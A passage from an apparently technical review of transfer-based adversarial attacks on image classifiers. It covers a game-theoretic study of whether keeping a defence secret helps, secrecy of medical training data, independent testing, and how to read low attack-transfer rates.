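A developer might also hide whether a network has any defence. Fenaux and colleagues measured how much this secrecy helps by running nine attacks from 18 source networks against 163 targets. The defended networks came from a public collection of models built to resist adversarial examples.

Attackers did best when the source and target were either both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets misclassified an average of 77.41% of images when the source was undefended, but only 20.70% to 28.21% when it was defended. Defended targets had an error rate of 14.82% when the source was undefended and 19.43% to 21.28% when it was defended. These rates include ordinary mistakes, which were 5.98% for undefended targets and 12.28% for defended ones.

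Matching the source to the target helped some of the better attacks even more. VNI-FGSM, which combines momentum with gradients from nearby images, added 3.40 percentage points of error on defended targets when the source was ordinary and 17.19 when it was defended. Testing defended networks only with attacks from ordinary sources can therefore greatly understate the danger.

Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice of networks as a game. The attacker wants as many errors as possible, the developer wants as few as possible, and each chooses a defended or undefended network. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target's error rates were:

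| Attacker's source | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the developer has to announce the choice, a defended network is best, and the error rate is 36.41% when the attacker responds with a defended source. If the choice can be kept secret, the developer does better by choosing at random, using an undefended network 21.53% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever source the attacker picks, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points. Knowing the attacker's choice would help the developer only slightly more. Against a defended source, an undefended target would have an error rate 1.57 points lower than a defended one.

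Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, disclosure helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. Their results support this, but the effect of disclosure is small compared with that of the defence. Against VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the developer's choice would cause an error rate of 85.55% on undefended targets and 29.47% on defended ones.

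The disadvantage of transparency also depends on a rule of the game that makes a transparent developer commit to one kind of network. A developer could instead publish the odds of using each kind and keep each choice secret. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the attacker could not benefit from knowing the odds, and the error rate would stay at 36.07%.

This experiment measured how much protection comes from hiding a defence rather than training data. The medical results suggest that hiding training data can protect much more, since training the source model on other patients' data reduced the average attack's effect by 29% to 57%.

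### Secrecy and outside testing in medicine

Low transfer protects a medical network only while its training data stay secret. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images, with patient details, on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Nothing suggests that these included any particular network's training data, but they show that "private" medical images are not always hard to obtain. Some likely attackers, such as clinics that submit fraudulent claims, already work inside the healthcare system.

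Keeping a model's design secret hinders testers as well as attackers. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating a medical system simulate various attacks and differences between the source and target models, but a hospital or regulator that doesn't know the design has to guess which differences to simulate. In the eye experiment, a tester who guessed wrong about pre-training would have missed most of the target's weakness. An attacker might well guess right, because ImageNet weights are a common starting point.

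The two recommendations are compatible if the developer gives independent testers confidential access to the design, the weights and, where the law permits, the training data. The public could then see the results but not the details. Testers would also need to attack the network directly. If they only test transfer, they can't tell whether the network is robust or the attacks from the chosen source network happened to miss its weaknesses.

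What the developer keeps secret also matters. If the key, a random selection of features, leaks, the developer can draw a new one and retrain the last layers. Replacing a leaked collection of patient images is far harder. A defence that still works when everything except the key is public would allow more outside scrutiny, but Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues tested theirs only against attackers who did not know it existed.

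### What a developer may infer from a low rate

Suppose a developer tests 490 adversarial images and none of them fools the target. If the images are a random sample of those an attacker would use, the true success rate is probably below 0.6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That limit applies only to the same attack, distortion and pair of networks. Retraining the source from different starting weights or using a wider confidence margin in the attack could change the result.

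Whether a low transfer rate offers enough protection depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each altered image has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. That might be enough for a fraudster filing many insurance claims, but not for a forger who needs one particular photograph to pass. Katzir and Elovici's results suggest that the forger would gain little by trying new perturbations on the same photograph, because success depended mostly on the original image.

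A more informative test would use several source models, methods designed for transfer, and attacks that push inputs well past the source model's decision boundary. At least one source should share the target's architecture and pre-training, and another should be defended if the target is. The test should also include noise of equal size as a control. The developer should report the highest success rate as well as the average, since an attacker can choose the best method.

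The developer should then compare the result with a direct attack at the same distortion. If the direct attack also fails, and the developer has adapted it to any defence, that is some evidence that the network itself is robust. If it succeeds on nearly every image, the low transfer rate shows only that the tested sources were poor substitutes for the target in crafting attacks. The developer can expect some delay for attackers who have no better source and cannot query the network, but should plan for one of them gaining a better source or query access.
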